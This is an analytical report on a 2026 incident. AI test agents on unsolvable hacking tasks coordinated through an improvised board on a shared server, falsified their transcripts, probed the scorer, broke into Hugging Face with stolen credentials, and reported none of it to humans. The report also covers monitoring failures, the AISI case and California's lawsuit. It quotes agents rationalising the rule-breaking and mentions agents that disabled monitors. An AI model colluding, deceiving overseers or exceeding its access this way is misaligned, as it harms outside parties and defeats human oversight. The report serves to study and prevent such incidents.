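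They describe the experiment as an attempt to take down KAM1196A's target. But in the message, the recruiter asks for a final submission with a deliberately wrong flag, which sounds more like a test of the scorer. If so, KAM1196A was giving up much more than either agent realised, because OpenAI's scorer would have accepted the calculated flag and KAM1196A could have passed at any time.

EARLY[big] was an unusual recruit because it had a very large budget left. It was poisoned, and other agents wanted it to end its run early for an ambitious trip-wire experiment. It worried that this would forfeit its chance, but the others told it to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". It eventually agreed: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

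An experiment on the evening of 9 July may have caused several agents to stop running. Agents who had volunteered for it were testing a way to falsify their own transcripts by injecting too much text into the output of a command, and they all suddenly stopped posting. Another agent warned everyone to end the test. Wijk and colleagues found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before the warning, more than in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours, but they did not confirm that the experiment was the cause.

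### Was it altruism?

Altruism normally means giving something up for someone else's benefit. A poisoned agent believed that it would fail whatever it did, so by its own reckoning it had little to lose by helping others. EARLY[big] and KAM1196A both used this argument, as did the agents that pressured KAM1196A.

Agent 49903's behaviour suggests that the argument mattered. It had invented the trip-wire and was due to test a more ambitious version that might also have revealed whether a new cheat worked. But it was already confident in the flag it had calculated. The new trick would help only if that flag was wrong, and might ruin its submission, so it deleted its own trip-wire, while agents with little hope of passing accepted the risk.

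On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Cotra takes this as a sign that the altruism had limits. She says the agents would accept a loss for a large benefit to the others, but not for a small one. That is possible, but 49903's reasoning seems mostly about its own chances.

Having little to lose does not fully explain why the agents helped one another. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to set up a trip-wire, since it could never see the result. One agent noted this, called the work altruistic and did it anyway. Another thought that keeping a discovery to itself might be unfair to agents with their own tasks and deadlines. Nobody had told it to help them, and it considered the board risky.

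EARLY[big] also had the option of waiting to give up. Other agents were still looking for a way to erase evidence that they had seen their flags, and an agent with a large budget could have waited for them to find one.

Much of the everyday cooperation can be explained without altruism. Most of the agents had the same problem, so a general way past the judge would have helped every agent still running. In the sample of 100, only 21 mentioned peers, the collective or reciprocity as a reason for joining the attack.

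Explicit trades were rare. In one of the few examples, two agents were each keeping a modified target program in the cache, and one offered to guard the other's copy if the other did the same. In the messages that Wijk and colleagues print, nobody offers the three volunteers anything in return, though there was little to offer an agent about to end its run.

Wijk and colleagues also noticed no free-riding, meaning agents sticking to their own tasks while getting others to do the work that helped everyone. Agents did prefer projects that would benefit them, and a small fraction worked only on their own tasks. Of the investigators' twelve searches of the transcripts, one was for agents helping their peers and none was for free-riding, so they were much more likely to find helpful agents than free-riders.

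The agents seem to have given some weight to one another's interests. But in the clearest cases of an agent giving up its own task, it thought the task was probably lost.

### Training, instructions and copies

OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, and Patel suggests that this training may have rewarded agents as a group. If each agent had been rewarded when others succeeded, helping others would have become a habit. He compares this to the way people favour relatives who share their genes. This guess is reasonable and would explain why agents helped strangers whose tasks were unrelated to their own, but it leaves open whether the habit included anything like concern for the others.

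The agents may also have treated requests from their peers as instructions. A language model reads its task, the output of its tools and messages from other agents as text, and it has to work out which to obey. KAM1196A's remark about obeying the collective fits this explanation. But only 25 of the 100 agents in the sample joined the attack because of an assignment or a division of labour. KAM1196A also tried to postpone its experiment, and 49903 dropped one, so the agents did not simply follow orders.

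A third possibility is that the agents cooperated because they were copies of the same model. *Liquid intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, bases this argument on game theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both betray than if they both cooperate. If the players are exact copies that will make the same choice, they can only both cooperate or both betray, so even a selfish player does better by cooperating.

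The July agents were not quite in this position, because they ran on two models, had different tasks and budgets, and had read different things by the time they met. A poisoned volunteer, for example, faced a different choice from a recruiter with days left to run. In the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote, the agents refer to peers, fairness and the collective, but not to the idea that another agent would decide the same way.

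Copies can also behave alike without thinking about it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel says agents with the same underlying model and nearly the same prompt are "like one guy, really". If one is inclined to join in, most of the others probably will be too. This could explain why so many agents joined the attack, but not why they joined instead of refusing, since copies could all refuse just as easily.

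Patel also thinks the subject of the test may have mattered, because instructions to hack something could have put every agent in the same reckless frame of mind. Cotra says the investigators found no particular evidence for this. She thinks the impossible tasks are a much clearer part of the explanation, and notes that OpenAI has also described an agent breaking out of its sandbox during an impossible biology task.

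None of this explains why the agents' goodwill did not extend to people. *Liquid intelligence* rejects the idea that the agents cooperated because developers had tried to give them human values. It argues that agents with such values should also have cared about what the people running the company wanted.

### They knew it was out of bounds

The agents did not misunderstand their task. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model check between 10 and 30 transcripts and found that agents often acknowledged that they or others were doing something unintended. They found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of the test. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra."

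Another agent recognised that the attack was outside its task, then gave its reasons for taking part: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It did have no legitimate way to succeed, and every other agent it could see was breaking the rules, but neither reason makes the attack permissible.

Patel asked Cotra why the agents cared about a test score, since an evaluation, unlike training, does not change the model and so brings no reward. She replied that a model that tried hard only during training would be useless to customers, so its developer would keep training until the model also tried hard afterwards. A model that has learned to try hard everywhere will also do so in an evaluation that brings no reward.

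Ethical doubts sometimes did change what an agent did, and the investigators describe three cases in some detail:

- **A refusal.** One agent worked out that another was probably behind a Hugging Face account that had uploaded malicious datasets. It called this malicious activity and decided to stay away.
- **A limited attack.** An agent obtained a key that would have let it restart or delete machines that Hugging Face was using. It decided against this because of the ethical risk, but continued to explore Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials.
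- **A veto.** An agent found email credentials in the rented computing environment that the agents had broken into. It thought of sending a polite email to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, wondered whether this would be appropriate, and asked the board for its consent or a veto. Agent 38148c vetoed the plan as social engineering, meaning the manipulation of people to get into a system. The first agent accepted this.

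The veto is the strangest of these cases because 38148c was the agent that found the Hugging Face credentials and made the first breach. It apparently saw contacting a real person as more serious than breaking into a company's servers. Elsewhere, the example of their peers helped agents overcome their doubts, but here a single objection was enough to stop a plan.

Nobody knows how common such restraint was. Most of the agents already established on the board joined the attack, and the rest may have been busy with something else rather than refusing. Wijk and colleagues mention a few other agents that made small changes for ethical reasons but still took part, and conclude that such concerns rarely had much effect.

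### Why nobody told a human

No agent is known to have reported the attack or the cheating to a person. Wijk and colleagues searched all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to do so or considered it. The search produced ten results, of which three to six were genuine. The agents in those genuine cases were less than half of one per cent of the total, and all of them dropped the idea.

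According to the AI model that analysed these cases, the agents had three main reasons for not reporting security problems to a person. One agent found exposed credentials, considered reporting them, and decided that this was not its task. Others saw no way to report anything. One of these recognised a "massive real HF security breach" and considered notifying someone, but concluded that there was no user. Some agents reported to the board instead. One found a private key in some logs, probably as a result of another agent's activity, and urged the agents on the board, the group most likely to have caused the problem, to contain it quickly.

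Patel finds the first reason weak, because hacking Hugging Face was not part of the task either. Cotra similarly objects to the second, saying that the agents had full internet access by then and could have emailed someone.

That is true, but the access came from a break-in, and an agent that took the rules seriously might have hesitated to use it. The agents concluded that there was no user to tell, which suggests that OpenAI had not given them a proper way to raise an alarm. But they never looked for one, although they spent days searching for forbidden ways to reach websites, the scorer and Hugging Face. The lack of an obvious channel is therefore at best a partial excuse.

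The agents' silence surprised Patel, who had thought that a conspiracy of AI agents would collapse as soon as one of them informed on the others. He now thinks this was too optimistic, because copies of one model do not check one another independently, as different people would. An agent running on an unrelated model might be more likely to speak up. Cotra doubts that freely available models, which will be much less capable than the most advanced ones, could keep them in check.

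### What written reasoning can show

The evidence shows what the agents knew more clearly than why they acted. An agent that writes that it has no permission to attack Hugging Face must in some sense have that information available when it chooses its next step. It is much harder to tell from the same passage whether the agent attacks out of loyalty, habit or hope of improving its own score, particularly when it gives three or four reasons at once.

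There is some reason to think the agents were candid in their chain of thought. They went to great lengths to falsify the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned about anyone reading their reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to manipulate that reasoning to fool the scorer. This makes deliberate deception less likely, but it doesn't rule out rationalisation, in which an agent is already inclined to do something and then produces an acceptable reason for it.

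*Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack*, an analysis of attack code that a public repository had captured automatically, cautions that conclusions about the agents' psychology and motives are subjective and less well supported than others. Such code can confirm what the agents did at Hugging Face but gives little evidence of what they hoped to gain.

To find out which reasons mattered, researchers would have to change the agents' circumstances and see whether they behaved differently. Cotra says the investigators could not do this because OpenAI had shut down the main model. Several experiments would be useful:

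| Change to the experiment | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Tell some agents that having seen the flag will not count against them | If far fewer of them volunteer, the belief that they were doomed explains most of the sacrifices |
| Ask for help with a cheat that can work only for other agents' tasks | Whether agents help when they have nothing to gain |
| Send the same request from a copy, an agent on a different model and an automatic program | Whether they favour copies of themselves or comply with almost anyone |
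| Replace the hacking tasks with impossible tasks in another field | Whether the subject of the test encouraged the misbehaviour |
| Provide a simple, permitted way to contact a person | Whether they kept quiet because they saw no channel |

Researchers could also replay individual decisions. An agent's situation consists largely of text, so they could restore KAM1196A's transcript up to the point where it volunteered, then run the model many times with and without the recruiter's message. If it volunteered just as often without the message, the pressure probably made little difference. They could test the effect of its belief that it was poisoned in the same way.

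Such a replay would be most informative on the research model, but only OpenAI could do that, because the company keeps the model's saved versions in restricted storage.

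## Whether the board was a freak event or a foreseeable one

OpenAI attributes its agents' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. California, which sued the company in November 2026, argues that the attack was foreseeable. The cause affects what OpenAI needs to fix. Repairing the test and closing the server should prevent most repeats if the board came from bad luck. But if it came from the way OpenAI trains and tests its models, agents will probably try something similar on the next server they share.

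OpenAI's own figures strongly support its claim that these conditions helped to cause the board, but its claim that they seldom occur together is much harder to defend.

### Stuck agents with time to spare

The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved supplied 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, and the other 700 supplied only 7%. Allowing for the sizes of the two groups, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up:

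(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI doesn't say whether the 93% counts each task once or every time an agent mentioned it. If it counts each task once, the agents discussed at most 15 of the 700 solved tasks, even if they discussed every unsolved one.

The ratio probably overstates the effect of difficulty, because an agent that solves its task submits the flag and leaves, while a stuck agent keeps posting. Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may also have been possible but too hard for the models OpenAI had tried. Even so, the gap is large enough to leave little doubt that stuck agents were the board's main users.

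But being stuck was not enough to make an agent use the board. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000 and spread them evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had an unsolved task. Only about 1,200 agents used the board, so most of the stuck ones never did.

Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer joined the board more often, which seems to account for part of the difference. OpenAI does not comment on the size of this effect in its comparison of reasoning effort levels, writing only that participation "could rise" with task difficulty and the number of reasoning tokens.

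This comparison may be better evidence of a cause than the task figures, because OpenAI set the reasoning levels. It would be weaker if the company gave the highest levels to particular models or tasks. It also fits two explanations, since a long run gives an agent more time both to come across the board and to run out of legitimate ideas.

Some of the agents' budgets were far larger than any OpenAI sells. This is the company's best argument for calling the episode an outlier, because few customers could have kept an agent running long enough to get into this situation.

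### Rare for one agent, likely among thousands

Within the July experiments, though, the conditions were common. More than a fifth of the tasks were unsolved, their makers had warned that some might be impossible, and OpenAI had chosen a persistent model and large budgets. The messages were linked to these conditions, because the agents that wrote them were stuck and had time left.

The number of agents also matters. Suppose that only one agent in 10,000 would ever think of leaving a message for strangers. Among *n* agents, the chance that at least one does so is

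1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*

This comes to about 1% for 100 agents and about 86% for 20,000. One such agent may be enough, because the others only have to find what it wrote. The rate of one in 10,000 is invented, but any behaviour that is rare in a single run can be close to certain to appear in a large enough experiment.

The real rate of such boards was probably not tiny, since agents started two on 8 July and had used others in May and June. These cases are not fully independent, because the research model may have learned from the earlier boards during training, but that would make the July board less of an accident.

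OpenAI runs tens of thousands of agents at once, so it has to plan for some of them starting a board, even if very few would.

### What training had reinforced

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning and actions in millions of records from earlier training and tests. It found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, and that such channels tend to begin when an agent writes a note on shared infrastructure for its own use, perhaps as extra memory or to test how a system behaves. Another agent then finds the note, realises it is not alone, and starts using the same place to collaborate.

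The July board began in much the same way, with PHASEONE10841's test folders. OpenAI believes its training probably made using Artifactory as a message board more obvious to the agents.

In one of the training runs that produced the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same. The more serious kind, such as passing other agents data they were not meant to have, rose sharply. OpenAI plots this kind on an enlarged scale, so it probably remained uncommon even then. Anyone monitoring that run would have had to look at what the unauthorised messages contained, not just count them, to notice the change.

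OpenAI found a similar rise in agents probing parts of their environment that they were supposed to leave alone. It gives two examples from training:

- An agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site so that the post showed a particular time of updating. The site offered no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had far more power over the machine than intended, and used this to change the time.
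- An agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and handed in the copy.

Both agents received a reward. The first example closely resembles what happened in July on a smaller scale, since the agent could not complete its task as intended, kept looking, and found something it was not supposed to use. So by July the research model had already met such situations and had sometimes been rewarded for handling them badly.

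This is strong evidence against a freak event, but it doesn't prove that the rewards caused the July behaviour. A model usually becomes more capable during training, and a more capable agent would find more loopholes even if nobody had rewarded it for doing so. OpenAI also doesn't report a comparison with a model that had the same training without these rewards.

### Three warnings

OpenAI's staff came across the agents' activity on Artifactory three times before the July board began. OpenAI describes the warnings as follows:

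| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
| 27 June | A security tool detected an agent scanning the research network. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network | The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test |
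| 5 July | After Artifactory failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | They took the server offline, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to its maker, JFrog. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July |

The warning of 27 June is the hardest to reconcile with the word "unexpected". The responders knew about the board, which test was responsible, and that the agents were using the server to get further into the network. Agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory only the day before. Yet when the server failed a week later, the leaders in charge of incident response did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. The responders' information had not reached the people who decided when the tests could restart.

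The attack on Hugging Face also had a precedent. On 26 May, more than six weeks earlier, OpenAI's agents tried several of the attack's first steps during an unrelated experiment that allowed internet access. They found six Hugging Face login tokens that their owners had left exposed, used them to create a repository and set up a relay for their own web traffic, and asked for access to two restricted datasets. OpenAI has no evidence of a link with the July attack and doesn't say whether anyone noticed this activity at the time.

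OpenAI was also slow to suspect its own agents afterwards. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. It discovered evidence of its agents' involvement only on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored at another company. Hugging Face had independently found traces of OpenAI's server.

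People who study AI risk did not expect the attack either. Cotra titled her essay on it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Her surprise is some evidence in OpenAI's favor, because it suggests that an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents was hard to imagine beforehand. But unlike Cotra, OpenAI had access to the May and June warnings when they arrived.

Some parts of the episode were more foreseeable than others. After 27 June, OpenAI had good reason to expect that its agents would communicate through Artifactory again, especially since they could still create folders after its repairs. It also had some reason to expect them to misuse other people's credentials. It had much less reason to expect about 1,200 agents to organise themselves within days, or 700 of them to attack the same company.

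### An alarm a day earlier

OpenAI claims that its present monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, which means early on 10 July at the latest. By then the main board had existed for almost 30 hours, and the agents could already calculate their flags and alter their records. An alarm at that point could have prevented the attack, but it would have come too late to prevent the board.

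The claim is also retrospective, because OpenAI made it after learning what the agents had done. OpenAI doesn't say how often the same system raises false alarms, and people soon start to ignore a monitor that pages them many times a day over harmless behaviour. The claim would be more convincing if OpenAI had fixed the monitor's settings first and then tested it on a mix of incidents and ordinary runs without telling its operators which were which.

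Before July the company had used such monitoring mainly on its internal coding agents. Extending it to the riskiest tests would have been an obvious precaution.

OpenAI's new procedure for responding to alerts may matter more than the monitor, because an alert does not help much if the people who receive it let the test continue, as they did on 27 June. Staff paged about a severe alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the responders in June would have had to stop the test, because they had found that the alert was real.

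Besides training its agents to be warier of one another, OpenAI announced other changes in August that bear on the board:

- Risky code runs in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls.
- Unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs becomes one of the triggers for escalating an incident.
- OpenAI will test how its models behave even when it intends to use them only internally.
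- During training, set thresholds determine when misbehaviour is serious enough for staff to contain it immediately, correct it during the run, or deal with it before the next one.

Several of these measures were still in development when OpenAI announced them. If they work, they would address causes other than chance. A company that thought the July board was purely a coincidence would have little reason to change its training or to make contact between agents a standard trigger.

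*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The disclosure did not involve another message board, but it bears on the claim that monitoring would have raised an earlier alarm about the July agents, because a monitor can't catch agents that turn it off.

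### Channels outside OpenAI

Similar behaviour has appeared in at least one other company's model, which suggests that the board was not peculiar to the research model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a case within weeks.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in late July 2026 in which agents had to break into a simulated computer network and find protected data. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs.

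In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. In another case, an agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for using accounts and files it had set up, and later agents found and used these.

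This exchange was tiny compared with the July board, and AISI describes nothing like the coordinators, vetoes or signed messages at OpenAI. But it started the same way, with an agent leaving a message in a public place for others it had never met. It also appeared in a test of only 122 runs. If one agent in 10,000 were inclined to do this, the chance of seeing it in a test that small would be about 1%. The models and the setup were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the inclination is more common than one in 10,000.

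The AISI case also casts some doubt on how much impossible tasks matter. In several runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge without going beyond its task. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage agents to break rules, but some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI doesn't say in its summary whether the agent that offered to collaborate was one of them.

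Several things limit what the AISI case shows. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not have to break out of anything, and it had not told them to avoid deceiving people. AISI is also unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world. Like OpenAI, it had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests, so neither case reveals much about how agents behave in ordinary use.

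Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models in the July attack had tended to make and use various kinds of improvised boards since at least May. Wijk and colleagues add that such boards have appeared in incidents with other companies' agents, but they link only to the AISI case, so this should not count as a second example. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* reconstructs a better candidate, an episode in which agents coordinated through a public wiki.

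The kinds of misbehaviour that individual agents showed in July were already well known. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had published a review in May 2026 of 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The incidents involved internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and included sandbox escapes, invented results and attempts to cover tracks. OpenAI had contributed to the review and could read about most elements of the attack two months before it happened. The Decoder's examples do not include cooperation among agents with no prior contact.

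### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismisses talk of rogue machines as science fiction. Bonta argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable, removed their safeguards, and tested them without proper oversight in an environment with exploitable flaws. He also alleges that OpenAI had assured the public that it strictly controlled such tests.

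According to Boone, Bonta argues that the company's conduct is a public nuisance under California law because it could endanger the public and critical infrastructure. Besides damages, he is asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), he also described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". The newspaper doesn't explain what counts as an incident or how many involved agents communicating with one another, so the number adds little to what we know about message boards.

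The California Attorney General makes these allegations "based on information and belief" and has yet to prove them. But OpenAI's own technical report supports one of the most important, that the company "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack. "Missed" seems fair for the leaders who did not know about the board in early July. But the staff who let the test continue on 27 June had not missed the sign, because they understood what the agents were doing. They may have had sensible reasons, but OpenAI has not published them.

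The complaint is weaker where it suggests that OpenAI learned what had happened from Hugging Face. OpenAI says its own staff found the Hugging Face credentials and contacted Hugging Face, which then confirmed the connection. Either way, OpenAI found out a week after the attack had ended.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", The Straits Times reports. He also pointed to OpenAI's published technical reports, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions.

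This reply is in tension with the claim of a rare confluence, because if every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI had reason to prepare for it. The two positions are compatible if the company means that misbehaving agents are common and only this particular attack was exceptional. But California can argue that OpenAI took an obvious risk without showing that anyone could have predicted the attack in detail.

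AISI writes that switching off filters and allowing internet access had been common practice in such tests, and admits that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. If careful organisations were doing the same, OpenAI may not have been unusually reckless. But a widely shared risk can still be foreseeable, and OpenAI received warnings in May and June that AISI did not.

### What would settle the cause

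Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack in July, METR proposed a way to investigate such incidents. Outside researchers would run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. They would also interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training records for earlier cases. The Decoder reports that METR also recommended ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether its behaviour changes. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

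The August investigation by Wijk and colleagues was much narrower. It involved six days on OpenAI's premises and included no questions about training. OpenAI has searched its training records itself, but nobody has published an ablation test.

An experiment could separate several explanations that currently fit the facts equally well. Researchers could train one version of a model without exercises that use the official collaboration tool, and another without episodes that rewarded agents for improvising a channel. They could then put many copies of each version on an empty shared server and count how often an agent tried to contact the others.

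If removing the rewarded episodes made the behaviour disappear, OpenAI could probably prevent it by keeping such episodes out of training. If the behaviour disappeared only when the researchers removed the collaboration exercises, the company would face a harder choice, because it wants its agents to work together. If neither change made a difference, the cause would more likely be general persistence, or something the model had learned from human writing before this training. Training a leading model several times would be very expensive, so researchers would probably have to start with smaller models and hope the results carry over.

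Testing OpenAI's claim about several conditions coinciding would take a different, cheaper experiment. Researchers could run agents under all eight combinations of solvable or impossible tasks, small or large budgets, and servers that are empty or already contain messages. If OpenAI is right, agents should start boards almost only when the task is impossible and the budget large, and should rarely misbehave seriously unless they find messages from others. If agents with solvable tasks and small budgets also left notes for one another, the conditions OpenAI lists would not be necessary for a board to form.

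The company could settle some of this without running new experiments. It knows how many agents it launched on each task and with what budget, so it could publish the share of each group that joined the board. It could also say how often agents in training had started channels before the first known message on 12 May.

What OpenAI should have foreseen depends on what its staff knew, which no experiment on the models can establish. The most useful evidence would be records showing what the internal team reported in late May, whom the responders told on 27 June, and why they let the test continue. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and tests. If it does not publish those records, California's lawsuit may make them public.

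## How far the record of the board can be trusted

Almost everything outsiders know about the agents' reasoning comes from the six days that Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent at OpenAI. The company set the dates, agreed on the questions with them, supplied the data, and could remove anything it had not already made public. The investigators had far more text than they could read, so they gave most of the reading to an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack.

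These limits matter less for message counts, which anyone with a copy of the board can check, than for findings about what the agents wanted or whom they tried to deceive, which are largely a matter of interpretation.

### Three visits

OpenAI had planned a single visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. Wijk and colleagues began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the board. OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts while they worked, but did not give them the full copy of all 1.2 million entries until late on the last day. They warned in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

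The investigators returned on 5 and 6 August. In their second draft, they wrote that their transcripts seemed to hold only a minority of the activity behind the attack. OpenAI then gathered a much fuller set and invited them back for 15 and 16 August. The final set contained about 1,300 transcripts, all with the agents' original chains of thought. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

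The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which they value at about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. They could hardly have managed without it, because many transcripts run to several million tokens. Even if each had only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them all.

### Testing whether the data were complete

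OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out how much this missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent look for their authors in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent traced only three of these to their authors. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts for the same 15 messages and found six.

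Fifteen messages are too few for a good estimate, so OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack. It traced 25% of them and, allowing for some it had missed, estimated the true share at roughly 30%. So the investigators had been trying to explain the attack with more than two thirds of the relevant activity missing.

OpenAI selected the final set more simply, by looking for ExploitGym agents whose transcripts mentioned the board's location. Wijk and colleagues drew another 100 random messages from 7 to 13 July, leaving out pieces of files, and told an AI agent to search exhaustively for their authors. It found the exact action that had produced 93 of them. For six others it found the likely author but not the action, and it could not trace the last one. (The rows of their results table add up to 101, so one count must be too high. The total traced is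 still at least 99.)

A sample of 100 leaves some uncertainty. If a share *p* of all the messages came from agents in the set, the chance of tracing at least 99 out of 100 would be

*p*^100 + 100 × *p*^99 × (1 − *p*)

This falls to 2.5% when *p* is about 94.6%, the lower end of the usual 95% interval. The upper end is 99.97%. The investigators' estimate of "well over 95%" is therefore probably right but slightly stronger than this test can justify. For the 93 messages traced to an exact action, the interval runs from about 86% to 97%, which fits their estimate that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of the activity on the board.

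This coverage is good enough to describe what most agents did, but there could still be a gap around one important event. If missing agents wrote 5% of the messages, that would be about 3,500 messages.

After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. Once they had nearly all the transcripts, they could see who had written and read a message, and follow a project from one agent to the next. They also discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own records, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

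But they did not have time to repeat everything. For example, their finding that no agent thought the attack was part of the test comes from only 10 to 30 transcripts in the earlier, less representative set. Zero cases in 30 transcripts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%, and zero in 10 with a rate of up to about 26%.

### Gaps, false entries and uncertain times

Most transcripts are missing a small part of what the agent did. Resets erased some stretches, and some transcripts seem to end too early. In the tracing test, three messages were dated between half an hour and three and a half hours after their authors' transcripts ended. The missing endings are a particular problem because agents submitted their answers at the end, and the investigators already knew little about those answers.

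OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication on Artifactory. The estimate does not cover the information agents exchanged through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face, and the investigators had no complete copy of those exchanges.

The copy of the board, which OpenAI made on 20 July, may also differ from what the agents originally wrote. OpenAI says that by 19 July agents had administrator permissions on the machines running Artifactory, which probably let them delete or change messages. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely to have altered the record much. They found earlier attempts to delete messages but none that succeeded, and the agents had little reason to try. But they saw no transcripts from 19 July, so they could not check.

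The investigators found small falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, but these were obvious and would hardly mislead a reader. Their search missed some, including one by PHASEONE10841, so the true share is probably higher. A successful falsification might leave no trace, but if there were any, the investigators would expect to see some half-successful ones too, and they found none.

The times of events are more reliable than the transcripts alone would allow. Messages on the board had timestamps, but each transcript gave only an approximate start and end time. The investigators looked for moments when an agent happened to see the current time, such as in a website's reply, and estimated the times in between from the number of steps the agent had taken.

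They tested this method by hiding known times one at a time and estimating each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The test probably makes the method look better than it is, because agents tended to see the time repeatedly within a short period, which made the hidden times easy to estimate. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for the ten that fell between known times were within a few minutes.

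The order of the main events is therefore reliable, but the order of two discoveries made within minutes of each other may not be. The search for falsified entries, for example, turned up one that seemed to predate the board. The investigators think this was an error, and that the entry was either misdated or not a falsification.

### The model that did the reading

Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol searched and summarised the transcripts, often directing further copies, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read many of the board's messages and some parts of the transcripts themselves, but Sol had usually chosen those parts. The investigators ran twelve searches of the whole collection for particular kinds of behaviour. Two of these were about joint projects and team structures, and the investigators had no time to read much of the resulting analysis.

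Sol made some plain mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. It also invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors.

Sol's summaries also tended to adopt the agents' point of view. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, and described the change as harmless diagnostics. Sol's summary didn't make clear that the agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators then asked another copy of Sol to review the case. Its review made the account worse by suggesting that the first copy might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, since other agents on the board had approved it.

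The investigators worry that Sol made the agents look more honest, more impressive and better coordinated than they were. The agents may therefore have tried to mislead people more often, or achieved less by working together, than the investigators believe.

The investigators could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. It had cooperated with other agents in July on things it knew were unwanted, and reading their transcripts might have encouraged it to do so again. The investigators noticed no lies but are not confident they would have noticed any.

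OpenAI does not report repeating any of the analysis with another company's model. This would be a useful check because it requires only the transcripts, and people could then read the passages where the two models disagreed. OpenAI might not want to send its models' reasoning to a competitor, but it could run a freely available model on its own computers.

The figures for what the agents were working on are especially rough. They come from a list of about 110,000 messages that the investigators reconstructed from the transcripts. The list is far longer than the board itself, partly because it seems to include messages that agents tried and failed to post. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, sort the messages by project, but they did so at the last minute and never checked how much of the surrounding text Terra had seen. Errors in the list or the sorting could not explain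 the rush towards Hugging Face on 11 July, but they could easily have made the estimate that 60% of messages concerned the attack noticeably too high or too low.

The message counts by type come from fixed rules about how a message begins, so they do not depend on Sol's or Terra's reading in the same way. But AI agents wrote most of those rules, and some worked badly. One rule labelled 351 messages as coming from trip-wires, and the investigators believe most of these are false positives.

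### What OpenAI controlled

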